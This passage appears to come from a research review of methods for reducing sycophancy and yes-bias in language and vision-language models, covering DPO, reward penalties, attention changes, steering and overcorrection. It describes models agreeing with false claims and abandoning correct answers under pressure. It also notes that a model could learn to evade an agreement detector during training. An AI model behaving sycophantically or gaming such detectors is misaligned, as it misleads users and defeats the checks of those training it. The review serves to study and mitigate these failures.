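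After DPO on these pairs, models from the LLaVA 1.5, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL families answered "yes" less often on NaturalBench, a set of image questions whose correct answers are half "yes" and half "no". They overcorrected, answering "no" more often than "yes". This was especially true of the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, although its NaturalBench score rose from 14.9 to 18.2.

Supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers alone lowered the same model's score to 13.7, and it made all six models worse on most of the ten benchmarks. So balanced questions weren't enough to produce the improvement, and training also had to steer the models away from the wrong answers.

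### Penalising agreement in the reward

If a reward model favours agreement, developers can subtract a penalty for it. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops RLHF from making a model agree with a false claim more often than it did before. In the notation of their amplification result, it is

λ = max(0, (1/β) log(m₁/m₀))

where β is the strength of the optimization, and m₁ and m₀ are the average factors by which training multiplies the probability of agreeing and correcting answers.

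In the earlier example, the model starts by agreeing 30% of the time that Sydney is the capital of Australia, correcting the user curtly 50% of the time and explaining the correction 20% of the time. The rewards are 3, 0 and 2, respectively. At β = 1, m₁ is e³, or about 20.1, and m₀ is about 2.8, so the penalty is about 1.96. It keeps agreement at 30%, when it would otherwise rise to 75%. The explained correction still rises from 20% to about 52%, and the curt one becomes less common. The penalty therefore preserves the shift toward better corrections, but it doesn't bring agreement below its starting level.

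Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues suggest using one penalty for all prompts that contain a false claim. They haven't trained a model this way. The closest test they cite is by Papadatos and Freedman, who used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to detect agreement. Subtracting the probe's score from the reward reduced sycophancy when they generated several answers and kept the one with the highest reward.

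This method requires knowing which claims are false, since penalising all agreement would also punish a model for confirming true ones. It also needs a detector that stays accurate during training, because a model could learn to endorse a claim in ways the detector misses, for example by presenting only the evidence for it. The penalty targets deference, so it has no effect on neutral questions. Reducing yes-bias this way would require penalising any extra reward for the word "yes".

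### Changing the model's activations

Some researchers change how a trained model processes the prompt. In *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026) changed the attention weights, which determine how much each earlier part of the input influences the current step. Image models often give most of their attention to the system part of the prompt (everything before the image), although its tokens carry little information. In the last 8 of LLaVA-1.5 7B's 32 layers, the researchers moved all of this attention to the image and the question.

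This made the model say "yes" less often on all six of the paper's paired benchmarks and improved accuracy on five. Removing the attention without giving it to the rest of the input had little effect. The signal detection formulas suggest an explanation for the gains other than better use of the image. The table applies these formulas to some of the paper's results, assuming that every reply counts as "yes" or "no". POPE is the test that asks about absent objects.

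| Benchmark | "Yes" answers, before → after | Accuracy, before → after | Sensitivity (d') | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HallusionBench | 90% → 60% | 46% → 53% | 0.2 → 0.3 | −1.3 → −0.3 |
| NaturalBench | 86% → 67% | 60% → 66% | 1.0 → 0.9 | −1.2 → −0.5 |
| POPE, hardest subset | 58% → 46% | 82% → 85% | 1.9 → 2.1 | −0.3 → +0.2 |
| POPE, random objects | 50% → 42% | 90% → 89% | 2.6 → 2.7 | 0.0 → +0.5 |
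| MME | 42% → 29% | 79% → 73% | 1.7 → 1.6 | +0.3 → +0.7 |

The correct answer is "yes" for half the questions in each set except HallusionBench, where the share is 42%. In all five sets, the criterion moved towards "no" while the model's ability to tell right from wrong hardly changed. This improved results where the model had been saying "yes" too often and worsened them elsewhere. Chan and colleagues instead attribute the losses to the type of task. They think attention to the system part encourages a coarse impression of the image, which is enough for MME's questions about landmarks and films but not for questions that depend on a small detail. They may be right about why the criterion moves, but correcting the output probabilities could probably produce much the same shift, and could adjust its size to each benchmark.

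The usual method for reducing sycophancy is steering, which subtracts a sycophancy direction from the model's activations while it answers. Steering requires no retraining, but the direction may also encode other traits. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) lists internal features that appear to oppose sycophancy. The paper describes one of them as rejecting a user's pretence, and in its sample text the user is told that the inquiry "comes across quite shallow". Steering along such a feature might make a model more contemptuous but no more accurate.

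### Inferring the cause from the cure

An intervention that removes a bias usually doesn't show which stage of training produced it. The output correction subtracts any constant bias, whether it came from web text, example answers or raters. Preference tuning in *VAPR* reduced LLaVA 1.5's yes-bias but can't have caused it, because the model's developers had used supervised fine-tuning but not preference tuning.

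Changing a suspected cause and repeating the training is more informative. When Blank and colleagues swapped the models that had written the preferred and rejected answers, capitulation almost disappeared, which is good evidence that the pairing mattered in that training run. Negative results are harder to interpret. Filtering out the most suspicious preference pairs barely helped, but the model may have learned the same thing from the remaining pairs.

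Output corrections transfer poorly between datasets, which is further evidence that a yes-bias isn't just a fixed preference for one word.

*RBCorr* also tests how much of the bias comes from the prompt rather than the question. Following Zhao and colleagues, it replaces the question with "N/A" or similar filler, keeps the instruction and the two worked examples, and corrects for whichever answer the model then prefers. In Llama 3.1 8B's base model, this correction removed about 90% of the bias on arithmetic questions and situations, 53% on properties and 30% on reading comprehension. Much of this base model's bias toward "no" was therefore present before it read a question. The worked examples could have caused some of that bias, so the result doesn't isolate a habit learned from pretraining text.

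### Overcorrection

A model isn't useful if it avoids yes-bias by always answering "no", or avoids capitulation by never changing its answer. *VAPR* and the attention experiment both overcorrected on some tests, and methods that reduce capitulation can do the same.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measures yielding, the share of right answers a model drops, separately from updating, the share of wrong answers it corrects. When a model had answered correctly, the researchers named a wrong answer and asked "Are you sure?". When it had answered incorrectly, they gave it a reference note that supported the right answer. Before any intervention, Llama 3.1 8B dropped 70.5% of its right answers and corrected 60.7% of its wrong ones.

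They then used DPO to train models to resist pressure, accept evidence, or do both. The next table shows the changes in Llama 3.1 8B in percentage points, with yielding to pressure first and updating on evidence second. Ideally, the first number is negative and the second positive.

| Dataset | Trained to resist pressure | Trained to accept evidence | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | −26.6, +0.1 | +20.7, +7.8 | −20.8, +11.9 |
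| PopQA (obscure facts) | −41.9, +9.6 | −26.4, +11.5 | −46.9, +13.5 |
| EX-FEVER (checking claims) | −32.9, −53.7 | +4.2, −12.5 | −26.4, +0.9 |
| AQuA (maths) | −25.9, −18.3 | +11.7, +15.0 | +11.1, +7.3 |

Training against pressure alone did the most damage on EX-FEVER, which tests claim verification and so is the closest of the four datasets to yes/no questions. The model became much less likely to abandon a right verdict, but it also stopped correcting most of its wrong ones. Training on both kinds of example worked better, but across four models it failed to improve both behaviours in 7 of 16 cases. Qwen3 8B rarely yielded before training, and training against pressure made it yield more often on all four datasets.

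Steering and supervised fine-tuning in the style of Wei and colleagues produced the same trade-off. A likely reason is that yielding and updating share many neurons and attention heads, and their steering directions partly overlap. When Ma and colleagues removed this overlap before steering, results on TruthfulQA improved modestly in some models.

Even without any intervention, models can give too little weight to what users say. All four models that Ma and colleagues tested updated less often when the same note began with "I think", by 7 to 15 percentage points on average. An intervention that reduces this weight further could make the problem worse.

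One precaution is to include training examples in which the user is right. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), the researchers wrote 1,000 preference pairs in which the user states an answer to a trivia question and asks "Am I correct?". The user is wrong in half the pairs, where the preferred reply disagrees, and right in the other half, where it agrees. Without the second half, a model could learn to disagree with everyone. Including it should also help to prevent a bias toward the word "no", since "yes" is the right reply half the time.

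Tests of an intervention should also include cases where the user is right. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) took 1,000 questions that a model had answered wrongly and added the right answer as an unsure user's suggestion. Models trained with the paper's method, which teaches them to reason for longer when they are uncertain, accepted 65% to 80% of these suggestions, depending on the model. Llama 2 accepted 72% with this training and 75% when it was instead prompted to reason step by step, but the prompt gave little protection against wrong suggestions. A high acceptance rate is therefore a good sign only if the model accepts wrong suggestions much less often.

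The evidence the user offers also matters. The rebuttals in *Don't Blame The Preferences* use invented evidence, both when they argue against a model's right answer and when they argue for the right answer after a wrong one. A model that switches to the right answer may therefore have been persuaded by a made-up citation. Ma and colleagues' reference notes are a fairer test of updating, because most come from Wikipedia or other existing sources.
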